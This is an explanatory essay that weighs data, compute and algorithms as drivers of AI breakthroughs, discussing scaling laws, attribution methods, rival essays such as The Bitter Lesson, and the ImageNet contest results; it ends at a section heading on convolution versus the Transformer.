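# Data, compute or algorithms: what drove the AI breakthroughs since 2016

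## Data, compute and algorithms, and what it means to credit one of them

Since 2016, AI systems have beaten the world's best Go players, predicted the shapes of proteins, written working software and proved theorems. Almost all of them are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a large number of adjustable values called parameters. A computer tunes the parameters by working through examples. Building a neural network takes three inputs. Data are the examples, such as labelled photographs, records of games or pages of text. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations the tuning takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The algorithm is the network's design together with the procedure for tuning it.

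Researchers disagree about which input deserves most of the credit for the breakthroughs. Part of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because they use "credit" in at least three senses and classify the same improvement differently when they measure progress.

### How training turns the inputs into a capable model

Language models, the networks behind chatbots, are the clearest example. Their parameters start out random. The network takes in a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the training procedure nudges each parameter in the direction that would have made the true next token more likely. This process repeats billions or trillions of times in a stage called pretraining. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes pretraining as training a compressor on a very large body of text, since a program that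 predicts text well can also store it in fewer bits. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks most other techniques harness the intelligence that pretraining produces.

In the next stage, post-training, developers train the model further on human ratings, worked examples or tasks with checkable answers, often by reinforcement learning (trial and reward). Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, lists solving science problems, writing code and being a helpful assistant among what a model learns at this stage.

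Researchers usually measure pretraining by the loss, which is how badly a model predicts text. If the model gave a probability of 0.1 to the word that came next, its loss on that word is −ln(0.1), or about 2.3. With a probability of 0.5, the loss would be about 0.7. The pretraining loss is the average over a long stretch of text, and lower is better. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so a loss of 2.3 corresponds to a perplexity of 10, which means the model does about as well as if it were choosing evenly among ten candidates each time. Researchers measure the loss on text kept out of training. For example, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses OpenAI figures measured on a fixed set of the company's own code.

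Loss is not capability. But Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and it has the great convenience of falling smoothly. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, explains that it drops along a predictable curve as developers add parameters, data and compute. Such a curve is a scaling law. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from this one:

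L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is a floor on the loss, which exists because text is partly unpredictable. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to experiments. The training compute is C ≈ 6ND, because each parameter takes about two operations per token to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out the correction. Training a model with a billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10^20 FLOP. A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a bigger network and more text, and that choice is part of the algorithm.

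### Amount of data, quality of data, and what "algorithmic progress" contains

The D in that formula measures the amount of data, not its quality. Quality is how much a network gains from each token, and it has changed a lot. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, contrast OpenWebText, a 2019 corpus of roughly 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked and upvoted, with UltraFineWeb, a 2025 corpus that draws on far wider scrapes of the web. Developers filter pages for corpora of this newer kind with a classifier trained to predict which text will improve a model.

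The quality of training data is harder to record than its amount, which affects how to read the literature. Ho and colleagues gathered published results for over 200 language models, with each one's parameter count, number of training tokens, date and perplexity. They fitted the formula above to these results, but allowed the "effective" number of parameters and tokens to grow at a constant rate over time. Any improvement that the real N and D fail to explain ends up in that time trend, which they report as algorithmic progress. The trend therefore includes the effects of both better optimizers (the rules for adjusting parameters) and cleaner corpora, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot tell the two apart.

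In many studies, then, "algorithmic progress" means everything left over after accounting for compute. In a newsletter essay, the research group Epoch AI calls the phrase "a bit of a misnomer" and prefers "software progress", meaning the fall in the training compute needed for a given capability, whether it comes from better algorithms or better data. Epoch also gives a reason to suspect that better data account for much of this progress. Its best guess is that software progress runs at about tenfold a year, which would mean a million-fold gain in efficiency over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. The designs of the two models do not look different enough to account for a gain that large. This evidence is only suggestive, because the tenfold figure is very uncertain (Epoch's 80% range is 2× to 50×).

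Data and compute can also be hard to separate. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger model BERT with about 3% of its training compute. The usual accounting treats this as an enormous software gain because it counts only the small model's training. It leaves out the compute that went into the large model, so part of what looks like better data is earlier compute.

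### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

Comparing the benefit of a cleaner corpus with that of a new optimizer requires a common unit. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed measuring an innovation by its compute-equivalent gain, the amount of extra training compute that would have improved performance by as much.

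The model above used 6 × 10^20 FLOP. If a new method reaches the same loss with 2 × 10^20, its compute-equivalent gain is 3. If the developer still spends the full 6 × 10^20 on the new method, the result is as good as the old method would have achieved with 1.8 × 10^21. That figure is the effective compute, which is actual compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain. If the developer's budget also grows tenfold, effective compute rises thirtyfold over the starting point. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that, since 2014, physical compute has grown about a million-fold and algorithms have improved about 22,000-fold (data quality included), so effective compute has grown about 22 billion-fold.

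This arithmetic assumes that the gain is 3 at every scale, but it may vary. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore define the gain as a function f(C), where the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. If f is flat, a university laboratory and a giant company get the same gain from the innovation. If f rises with C, the improvement is scale-dependent, and they found evidence that the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer was of this kind. Scale-dependence makes it hard to split the credit between compute and algorithms, because the measured gain from an existing invention grows as compute grows. A study that tracks efficiency over time will then record algorithmic progress even in years when nobody invented anything.

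The choice of comparison matters as much, because different baselines can give different but correct growth rates. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers, in which only part of the network processes each token. The series' compute-equivalent gain over the LSTM grows by about 63% a year. Its gain over an ordinary Transformer stays at 2, so the growth rate is zero.

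The credit algorithms get also depends on the performance target. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, point out that an easy target makes algorithms look unimportant, because an old method can reach it with a bit more compute. With a hard target, an old method might need an almost unlimited amount of compute, so algorithms seem to explain nearly everything. Erdil and Besiroglu found that the estimated pace of progress in image recognition can vary by about a factor of ten depending on the target.

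### Three meanings of "primary driver"

People sometimes use "primary driver" to mean the scarce input, the one limiting progress. The scaling law makes this precise. Suppose that for some model the parameter term, A/N^α, is 0.40 and the data term, B/D^β, is 0.05. Halving the data term lowers the loss by 0.025, while halving the parameter term lowers it by 0.20. Model size is the bottleneck, and more text would help very little. Historians of the field make the same kind of argument from dates. If a method had been in the literature for twenty years and the breakthrough came soon after someone assembled a large enough dataset, they conclude that the dataset was the missing input. The bottleneck is always specific to a moment, because once the developer has paid for a larger network, another input becomes scarce.

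Crediting an input can also mean that the result would not have happened without it. Necessity in this sense rarely singles out one input, because a language model needs text, chips and a network design. A necessary input can also show only a small efficiency gain, since compute savings barely reflect whether a change keeps training runs from failing. Patel and Han found that newer data had saved more compute than newer model designs, yet they warn against concluding that the design work mattered little. They argue that its main contribution was to make large amounts of compute usable at all. Long runs on big clusters tend to fail because the corrections to the parameters explode or vanish, or because the machines run out of memory. Gundlach and colleagues likewise observe that some changes with modest savings in FLOP make training markedly more stable.

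In the last sense, crediting an input means that it accounts for the largest measured share of the gain. This sense yields percentages, so it tends to dominate the quantitative papers. Measuring a share requires a unit (points on a test, loss, or multiples of compute), a starting point, an end point and a rule for dividing the total. When the inputs depend on one another, no such rule is neutral.

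Two people can agree on all the facts and still credit different inputs, one saying "data drove it" because data was scarce that year and the other saying "compute drove it" because compute has the larger share.

### Dividing a gain when the inputs need each other

Imagine a model that scores 10 on some test. Its developers have a new dataset and a new algorithm, and they try every combination.

| | Old algorithm | New algorithm |
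|---|---|---|
| Old data | 10 | 15 |
| New data | 20 | 60 |

Together the two changes add 50 points, but how much of that gain is credited to each depends on which comes first, even though the final model is the same. If the developers upgrade the data first, the score goes from 10 to 20 and then, with the new algorithm, to 60, so data gets 10 points and the algorithm gets 40. If they upgrade the algorithm first, the score goes from 10 to 15 and then, with the new data, to 60, so the algorithm gets 5 points and data gets 45.

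The standard fix is the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages each input's contribution over every possible order of adding the inputs. Data's share is (10 + 45)/2 = 27.5 and the algorithm's is (40 + 5)/2 = 22.5, which add up to the total gain of 50. With three inputs, there are six orders to average over. Erdil and Besiroglu introduced the method to this debate in their study of image recognition, and Ho and colleagues applied it to language models.

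Averaging gives a unique answer, but by convention. The new data alone adds 10 points and the new algorithm alone adds 5, while another 35 appear only when both are present. The Shapley value credits half of those 35 points to each. That split is fair in a formal sense, but it doesn't show which input "really" produced the points, and a reader who sees only "data 55%, algorithm 45%" cannot tell that most of the gain was joint.

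How much this matters in practice depends on how strongly the inputs interact. Sometimes their effects overlap instead of reinforcing each other. When Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the compute-equivalent gains of individual changes to a small model, they got 21.7×, but the changes together delivered 7.9×. Combining the separately measured gains would have overstated the total nearly threefold.

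Patel and Han crossed training corpora with model recipes from different years and found the gains mostly independent, with a simple sum of a data effect and a recipe effect explaining 88% of the variance in test scores. This is limited evidence that order hardly matters, because the same kind of sum explains about 80% of the variance in the four scores in the table above, where order matters enormously. The comparison is loose, since their grid is larger than two by two. Their figure also covers only data and recipes, not how strongly either depends on compute.

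## The rival accounts of where the breakthroughs came from

Most people who credit one input argue from the history of AI, asking what the winning systems had that earlier ones lacked, rather than estimating each input's percentage share. The best-known of these arguments are short essays, mostly by working researchers, and they reuse the same examples. Different writers cite IBM's Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as evidence for data, for compute and for hand-built expert knowledge.

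### The case for data

Three Google researchers made the case for data before the deep-learning boom. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, 2009) compared two collections of English. The Brown Corpus has a million words, with hand-corrected labels giving each word's part of speech. The other collection, which Google released in 2006, has counts from a trillion words of raw web pages, full of spelling mistakes and broken sentences. The researchers thought the millionfold difference in size more than made up for these flaws.

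Language models of the time guessed the next word by counting how often each candidate had followed the previous few words in the corpus. Researchers had worked for years on ways to estimate how likely a sequence was when the corpus lacked it, but in the experience of Halevy and colleagues, a simple model with a lot of data invariably beat an elaborate one with less. They also thought the availability of data explained which problems the field solved first. Translating is harder than sorting documents into categories, but people translate for a living, so huge sets of example translations already existed.

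Their most telling example is a program by James Hays and Alexei Efros that removed an unwanted object from a photo and filled the hole with pixels from other photos. The results were poor when it had thousands of photos to draw on, but quite good when it had millions. This is close to a controlled experiment because the algorithm stayed the same, though searching millions of photos also takes more compute. It doesn't show how well a better algorithm would have done with only thousands.

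Their claim was about the quantity of data, including messy data, while Patel and Han's finding about newer corpora is mostly about quality. Someone who credits the breakthroughs to data could mean either quantity or quality.

*Datasets Over Algorithms*, a 2016 Edge essay by the scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross, based its case for data on timing. It compared how old the key algorithm and the key dataset were when each of six famous results arrived.

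| Result | Key algorithm | Age (years) | Key dataset | Age (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | Hidden Markov model | 10 | Spoken *Wall Street Journal* articles and other texts | 3 |
| Deep Blue beats Kasparov, 1997 | NegaScout search | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | Statistical machine translation | 17 | 1.8 trillion tokens from the web and news | 0 |
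| IBM's Watson wins *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | Mixture of experts | 20 | 8.6 million documents from Wikipedia and similar sites | 1 |
| GoogLeNet classifies images, 2014 | Convolutional neural network | 25 | ImageNet, about 1.5 million labelled images | 4 |
| DeepMind's Atari player, 2015 | Q-learning | 23 | Arcade Learning Environment, over 50 games | 2 |

The algorithms were 18.2 years old on average (109 years in total), and the datasets were 2.7 (16 in total). Wissner-Gross concluded that datasets might have been the limiting factor. He hypothesized that the algorithms behind breakthroughs often go unused until a large, high-quality dataset makes them work, so prioritizing datasets could speed up breakthroughs about tenfold.

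### Testing the six dates

Wissner-Gross chose the cases, and all of them are successes. A fair test would also count the datasets that led nowhere and the new algorithms that quickly led to breakthroughs. His first case is also questionable. He describes it as human-level recognition of spontaneous speech, but Microsoft announced parity with professional transcribers on conversational speech only in 2016. GPT is an obvious seventh case, which came after he wrote. Google published the Transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built the first GPT on it a year later, using a collection of books that dated from 2015. Adding this case barely changes the averages (15.7 years for algorithms and 2.7 for datasets), but it is the only one of the seven in which the algorithm was newer than the dataset.

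The dating rules also favour his conclusion. His figures put the origins of all six algorithms between 1983 and 1992. He dates each algorithm from its original version, even though he says that five of the six winning systems used "a variant", but he dates datasets from their latest version. Watson's documents came from sources including Wikipedia, which opened in 2001, and Project Gutenberg, which began in 1971, yet he gives their age as one year because they were updated in 2010. If he had dated algorithms the same way, GoogLeNet's design would be zero years old, and the Atari method, which DeepMind first published in 2013, would be as old as its dataset. He could reply that the original idea was the hard part and the variants were tuning. That may be true, but it is the point in dispute, and the dates can't settle it.

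A dataset built for a task will nearly always be recent when a breakthrough on that task arrives. Researchers assemble one when they already suspect a method will work, so the causation can run from algorithm to data. They often use the same dataset to measure progress. For example, nobody could have reported near-human accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 categories before ImageNet existed.

The Atari result could be credited to compute as easily as to data. The Arcade Learning Environment contains games but no recorded examples of good play. DeepMind's program produced its own training data by playing the games, and the amount depended on how long the computers ran.

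The worst problem with the comparison is that it leaves out hardware. Teams trying to set a record generally use the newest machines they can get, so their hardware was probably as new as their datasets. The clearest example is Deep Blue, which ran on custom chess chips and could evaluate about 200 million positions a second, as the physicist and writer Nielsen points out in his notes on the debate. By Wissner-Gross's method, those chips would deserve at least as much credit as the 700,000 games.

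His dates show that the basic ideas often existed two decades before these systems, so a lack of basic ideas was not what delayed the systems. The dates cannot show whether the delay came from a lack of data, slow machines or the time needed to accumulate the improvements that separate GoogLeNet from the convolutional networks of 1989. His forecast has the same weakness. He suggested that, given the right training data, the algorithms and hardware of 2016 might be enough for machines to complete standardized human exams within a few years. Language models now pass such exams, but they use an architecture that Google published the year after his essay, and their developers trained them with far more compute than anyone used in 2016.

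### Four breakthroughs and four sources of data

The AI researcher Jack Morris updated the argument for language models in 2025, in Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI*. He pairs each of four big breakthroughs with a kind of data that developers were using at scale for the first time. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, was trained on ImageNet. Transformers were trained on the text of the web. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which turned text predictors into chatbots, used people's judgements of which answers are good. Reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, learned from verifiers, which are tools such as calculators and compilers that can check an answer.

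Morris argues that the underlying methods all existed by the 1990s. The rule for scoring next-word predictions goes back to Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s, and the kind of reinforcement learning used in post-training goes back to 1992. He also argues that without AlexNet, some other network would have learned from ImageNet, and that without Transformers, the field might have settled for LSTMs or state-space models, a newer rival design. But he credits research with making models cheaper, through work such as FlashAttention, a more efficient way of using a chip's memory.

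His evidence for the counterfactual is a project that spent about a year adjusting a state-space model in hundreds of ways, until it did about as well as the Transformer-based BERT on the same data. He takes this as a hint that a dataset limits what any design can learn from it. That seems too strong, because a team trying to match a target will tend to stop when it gets there, and two designs can perform equally well while both fall far short of the limit. The other substitute he mentions, the LSTM, looks worse. Gundlach and colleagues found evidence that the Transformer's advantage over it grows with compute, so without Transformers, the same results would have required a growing amount of extra compute.

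Morris himself describes the data sources as "unlocked", which makes it hard to separate the role of data from those of algorithms and compute. Web text existed long before 2017, and compilers are older than the web, but developers needed a method and a lot of computing to make use of them. With verifiers, the model writes the attempts and the compiler only marks them, so the training data are generated with compute in much the same way as the Atari player's were. His pairs are good evidence that every leap needed a new source of data, but someone who credits algorithms could accept the same list and say that the algorithm made each source usable.

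### The case for compute

The most influential statement of this view is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a two-page essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton describes a cycle that he sees repeated throughout 70 years of AI research. Researchers build what they know about a problem into the program, which is satisfying and helps at first. Then progress stalls, and eventually a more general method that uses far more computation does better. He thinks this happens because researchers plan projects as if the available compute were fixed, although the cost of computation has fallen exponentially for decades. With fixed compute, adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve.

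Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech and vision. In the 1970s the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored a speech-recognition contest. Some teams built knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract into their systems, and they lost to teams using statistical models that needed much more computation. In vision, researchers spent years designing detectors for edges and other features, and neural networks that learned their own features later replaced all of these detectors.

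Sutton credits search and learning, two families of algorithm, because they keep improving as compute grows. He contrasts them with built-in human knowledge, not with data, and doesn't say that compute is enough by itself. In his account of speech recognition, the later systems won with more computation "together with learning on huge training sets". Halevy and colleagues had used speech recognition as an example of data beating elaborate rules. Since the later systems had both more compute and more data, the speech example supports either account against hand-written rules but isn't evidence for one over the other.

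Of those who replied to Sutton, Nielsen examines the chess example most closely, and he calls Deep Blue a hybrid. It searched on a huge scale, but it also judged positions using about 8,000 features, many of which came from deep knowledge of chess. One gave a rook about half the usual credit for a file that was blocked only by a pawn able to capture an enemy pawn, and IBM's team thought this rule was critically important in the second game against Kasparov. Others came from expert analysis of games that the program's predecessors had lost.

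Nielsen grants that DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules and taught itself to play chess better than any human, which fits Sutton's prediction (although the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued that AlphaZero's designers built in more than the rules). But he guesses that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue on the computers of 1997. Sutton says that general methods win "ultimately". Nielsen complains that this could mean five years or a hundred, which is little help to a researcher choosing a method for the next five years.

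Sutton is not sure that language models bear out the bitter lesson, even though developers improved them largely by making them bigger. He said on a podcast in September 2025 that they use massive computation but are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", meaning the text they are trained on (quoted in slides for a talk, Rogers 2026). If a trillion words of human writing count as human knowledge, then GPT-3 is more like Deep Blue than AlphaZero, except that its knowledge came from a corpus instead of hand-written rules.

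### Which kind of compute, and how much longer

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, focused on the type of compute rather than the amount. Hooker (2020) introduced the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is the better idea. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had the main training method and the convolutional design by the end of the 1980s, but neural networks need enormous numbers of multiplications that can be done at the same time, and ordinary processors do only a few operations at once. Graphics chips, developed for video games, can do many at once. In 2012 Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later another team did the same task with two such cores and four graphics chips.

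This helps the compute account, since it explains why good algorithms lay unused for twenty years. But if a design's success depends on how well it suits the available hardware, that success is weaker evidence of its merit. Hooker discusses capsule networks, an alternative design for image recognition from Geoffrey Hinton's group, whose operations run poorly on today's chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the idea to Transformers and raises the concern that chips specialised for them will hold back alternatives such as text diffusion models, which might be better in the long run. These claims are very hard to check, because a decisive test would require running the losing designs at scale on chips that suit them, and nobody has paid for those chips.

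Hooker later came to doubt that more compute would keep bringing gains. Her 2024 paper, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, questioned whether bigger is always better, and her 2025 essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, argues that it is not. Her leading examples are small models that outperform much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms the 180-billion-parameter Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. She attributes such results to techniques that add little training compute, such as fine-tuning on instructions, distillation and prompting a model to reason step by step.

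These comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem, because a model's parameter count doesn't measure the compute used to train it. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, and Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion. At six operations per parameter per token, that is roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama-3 8B and 4 × 10^24 for Falcon, so Falcon used only about five times the compute despite having 22 times the parameters. BLOOM's developers trained it on fewer than 400 billion tokens, which puts its compute below that of Llama-3 8B. A fivefold saving is still impressive, but some of it is surely due to more and better data, and it doesn't show that extra compute had stopped helping.

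Her other, stronger argument is that scaling laws reliably predict the loss in pretraining but not how well a model does a job that someone wants done. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) partly supports this. It says the relationship between scale and performance has held across six orders of magnitude of model size, but cautions that it may break down beyond the range that developers have tried. Its example of the gap between loss and usefulness is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI discontinued even though its technical gains were in line with the scaling laws.

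### The case for algorithms

Six days after Sutton's essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied with *A Better Lesson* (2019). He starts from the convolutional network, the design behind deep learning's success with images. Its designers built in the assumption that an object is the same object wherever it appears in the picture. A network could in principle learn this from examples, but Brooks thinks learning would then take many orders of magnitude more resources.

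Brooks also calls the claim that learning systems succeed without human knowledge "sleight of hand". He argues that people still do the intellectual work when they choose the network's architecture and training procedure, and when they assemble and label the examples. He cites a self-driving car's network that mistook a stop sign with bits of tape on it for a 45 mph speed-limit sign. No human driver would do that, he argues, because stop signs are red. If engineers fix the problem by collecting and labelling millions more images, in his view they are putting in knowledge about colour just as surely as if they had programmed it.

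Sutton had already answered the first point in his essay, where he says that modern vision networks "use only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances". So both men accept that some structure helps, but they disagree about how much and for how long. The second point is harder to answer, though it is more an argument for human effort in general, including work on datasets, than for algorithms.

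Brooks also thought that compute was running out, because chips were improving more slowly and training was already beyond the budget of university departments. He was right about the universities' budgets, but compute kept growing because companies bought many more chips and spent far more on each training run.

Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, gave the reply that best explains when each side is right. Clark (2019), in *Import AI 143*, quotes him as saying that the most fundamental lesson of machine learning is the bias-variance trade-off. A very flexible model trained on few examples will fit chance features of those examples. If it sees only ten cats, all on sofas, it may learn to recognise sofas. A model with strong built-in assumptions avoids this, but if the assumptions are wrong, it keeps making the same error however much data it sees. The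 flexible model therefore does better when there is plenty of data, because strong assumptions hold a model back. When data is scarce, human knowledge has to fill the gap. Welling counted self-driving as a problem with too little data, which compute alone can't make up for.

On this view, design and data are partly substitutes, and Google researchers found a similar pattern in 2020. In *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained the Vision Transformer, a network with much less built-in knowledge of images than a convolutional one. After training on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, its accuracy was a few percentage points below that of convolutional networks of similar size, which fits Brooks's point. After training on 14 million to 300 million pictures, it matched or beat them, which fits Sutton's.

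The substitution works only where more data is available. Nielsen quotes the DeepMind researcher Danilo Rezende, who credits progress in protein folding and particle physics to combining machine learning with knowledge such as physical symmetries. Rezende thinks the bitter lesson applies more where such knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. That makes the case for algorithms strongest in the sciences, where an extra example may require a laboratory experiment, and weakest for text and photographs, which are almost free on the web.

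### Who gains from each account

The choice of account affects who gets money and recognition. In 2016 Nando de Freitas, of Google DeepMind, wrote that £20,000 buys three machines for AI research, while companies' experiments typically use hundreds or thousands, and that this gap worried him. François Chollet, also at Google, answered that "Hardware is the least of our worries" and that good open datasets in areas that matter were vastly more important. Both were describing what was scarce, which depended on where a researcher worked. A university group could not buy a thousand machines, but a Google engineer already had them and could reasonably see data as the bottleneck. Public money would go to computing clusters under de Freitas's diagnosis and to datasets under Chollet's. Clark, who reported the exchange in *Import AI*, took the view that data is useless without the machines to process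 it.

Within research, the usual complaint is that algorithms get too much credit. Wissner-Gross describes a tragedy of the commons in which attention, funding and promotions go to people who invent methods, though everyone would benefit from better datasets. Sambasivan and colleagues (2021) also found that model work was valued above data work when they interviewed 53 people building AI systems in India, Africa and the United States for uses such as health care and conservation. Their paper takes its title from one interviewee's remark, "Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work". Of the interviewees, 92% had seen neglected data problems cause trouble later in a project. People who label images for a living have an obvious interest in the data account too, but they have very little chance to publish their views.

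The compute account helps those who can raise capital. Nielsen quotes the writer Gwern Branwen's analysis of OpenAI as a company that bet on scale because it couldn't match DeepMind's headcount or Google's money. The bet needed so much compute that OpenAI, until then a pure nonprofit, set up a for-profit arm to pay for it. Investors in data centres also need the account to be true. Critics have a stake too. Hooker argues that faith in scaling has marginalised academics and led companies to stop publishing. In February 2026, *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million for her AI startup* (Kahn, 2026) reported that investors had backed her company's bet on smaller models. These interests don't make anyone's argument wrong, but they are a good reason to check the examples.

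Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who became a prominent critic of the industry, argued in *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021) that the advances of the 2010s came mainly from concentrated data and computing power, and much less from new science. A handful of technology companies owned the data and computing power, so universities that wanted to work at the frontier came to depend on them for access and funding, which made it harder for academics to criticise the companies. If she is right, the division of credit between data and compute matters less than it seems, because the same few companies controlled both.

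## ImageNet and image recognition

People on all sides of the debate over data, compute and algorithms have cited AlexNet's win in the 2012 image-recognition contest. The win can't settle the debate because AlexNet combined a new dataset, new chips and some new training methods. Later research on images is more informative because several teams changed one input while holding others roughly constant, and two pairs of researchers tried to measure the contribution of better algorithms.

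### How ImageNet came together

The contest used part of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues released in 2009. They took their categories from WordNet, a database that groups English nouns by meaning. For each category they gathered candidate pictures from Flickr and image search engines. They paid people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to check whether each picture showed a member of the category. According to *Datasets*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, about 49,000 workers in 167 countries did this over several years.

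By August 2014 ImageNet had 14,197,122 pictures in 21,841 categories, as Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues report in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). PASCAL VOC, an older contest, had 19,737 pictures in 20 categories in 2010.

ImageNet was smaller than an earlier collection, Tiny Images, which had 80 million pictures, each only 32 pixels square. Researchers had collected the Tiny Images pictures and labels automatically, and Russakovsky and colleagues thought the collection had too many errors to be a good test of algorithms. If a shortage of pictures had been the only obstacle, Tiny Images should have removed it. ImageNet's advantages were full-size pictures and labels that people had checked.

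From 2010 to 2017 its creators ran a yearly contest with 1,000 of the categories and about 1.2 million training pictures. Entrants submitted up to five guesses for each test picture, and the top-5 error is the share of pictures for which none was right. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) lists these winning results:

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | A system with hand-designed features | 28.2% |
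| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

A trained person gets about 5% wrong. The organisers ended the contest once the winners were far below that.

### What AlexNet changed

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes AlexNet, a network with 60 million parameters. Five of its layers are convolutional, meaning that they slide small filters across the picture and look for the same pattern everywhere. Sources give its error in the 2012 ImageNet contest as either 16.4% or 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The difference between AlexNet's two figures comes from data, because the lower one includes two extra networks that the team had first trained on all of ImageNet.

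Wissner-Gross's comparison of dates, which left out hardware, looks different when the chips and the newer training methods are included.

| Ingredient of AlexNet | Date | Age in 2012 (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network trained by backpropagation | 1989 | 23 |
| ImageNet | 2009 | 3 |
| Nvidia GTX 580 graphics card | 2010 | 2 |
| Rectified units in deep networks | 2010 | 2 |
| Dropout | 2012 | 0 |

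Rectified units are simple artificial neurons that learn faster than older kinds. Dropout switches off a random half of the neurons in some layers at each training step, which makes it harder for the network to memorise its examples. As with Wissner-Gross's cases, the algorithm was either decades old or new, depending on which version you count.

*AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, puts the compute used to train AlexNet at about 6.5 × 10^17 FLOP, roughly a millionth of what Llama-3 8B needed. Krizhevsky used two GTX 580 graphics cards, which cost about $500 each and could each do about eight times as many operations per second as an ordinary processor of the time. Training took five to six days, and would have taken well over a month without the cards.

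The contest offers some support for the case for algorithms, because the runner-up had the same 1.2 million pictures and did ten points worse, and the winner's graphics cards were cheap enough for almost any laboratory. But the contest didn't hold compute constant. Systems built on hand-designed features probably couldn't have made much use of the extra operations, so the ten-point gap reflects both the network and the chips. The software that Krizhevsky wrote to run convolutions quickly on the cards could count as an algorithm or as part of the hardware's contribution.

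Krizhevsky and colleagues also gave good evidence for the other explanations. Their network overfitted (learned accidental features of its examples) even with 1.2 million pictures, so it would probably have done badly on the much smaller earlier datasets. They said that the network's size was limited by the graphics cards' memory and by how long they were willing to train it, and they expected better results just from waiting for faster cards and bigger datasets. Yet they also found that removing any one of the convolutional layers made the results worse, although each held no more than 1% of the parameters.

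Three years after AlexNet, ResNet cut the error rate to 3.57% with far more layers but the same 1.2 million training images, so more data can't explain the improvement.

### Adding pictures to a fixed design

In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017), Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues asked what would happen if the dataset grew too. They used JFT-300M, a collection of 300 million pictures that Google had derived from its image search. Software had labeled the pictures using signals such as links between web pages, and about 20% of the labels were wrong. For example, the software sometimes confused tortoises with tortoise-shell glasses.

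The team trained a standard ResNet on this collection and then trained it further on ordinary tasks. The share of ImageNet pictures it identified correctly on its first guess rose from 77.5% to 79.2%, and its score on COCO, a test of finding objects within a scene, rose from 34.3 to 36.7. When the team trained on random subsets of 10, 30 and 100 million pictures, the scores grew with the logarithm of the number of pictures. Each tenfold increase in data therefore adds about the same number of points, which is why about 250 times as many pictures produced fairly modest gains. Larger networks gained more. On COCO, a 152-layer ResNet improved by about 3 points and a 50-layer one by 1.9.

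An earlier study with 100 million Flickr photographs had found that extra data stopped helping. Sun's team thought this was mainly because the study had used smaller, older networks. If so, the networks were the bottleneck, and it would be wrong to conclude that more data had no further value.

The subset experiment varied compute as well as data. Each network went through its pictures four times, so one with 30 times as many pictures also got 30 times the training compute. Other results in the paper help to separate the two. On the team's own COCO validation set, a network trained on ImageNet alone scored 34.5 after 5 million steps, while one trained on JFT-300M scored 35.0 after 12 million steps and 36.8 after 36 million. Switching to the much larger dataset with some extra compute therefore added half a point, and tripling the steps on the same pictures added another 1.8. More steps would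 have done little for the ImageNet network, because Sun and colleagues had already trained it until it stopped improving. The new pictures mattered mostly because they allowed the network to keep improving with more compute.

### Convolution against the Transformer

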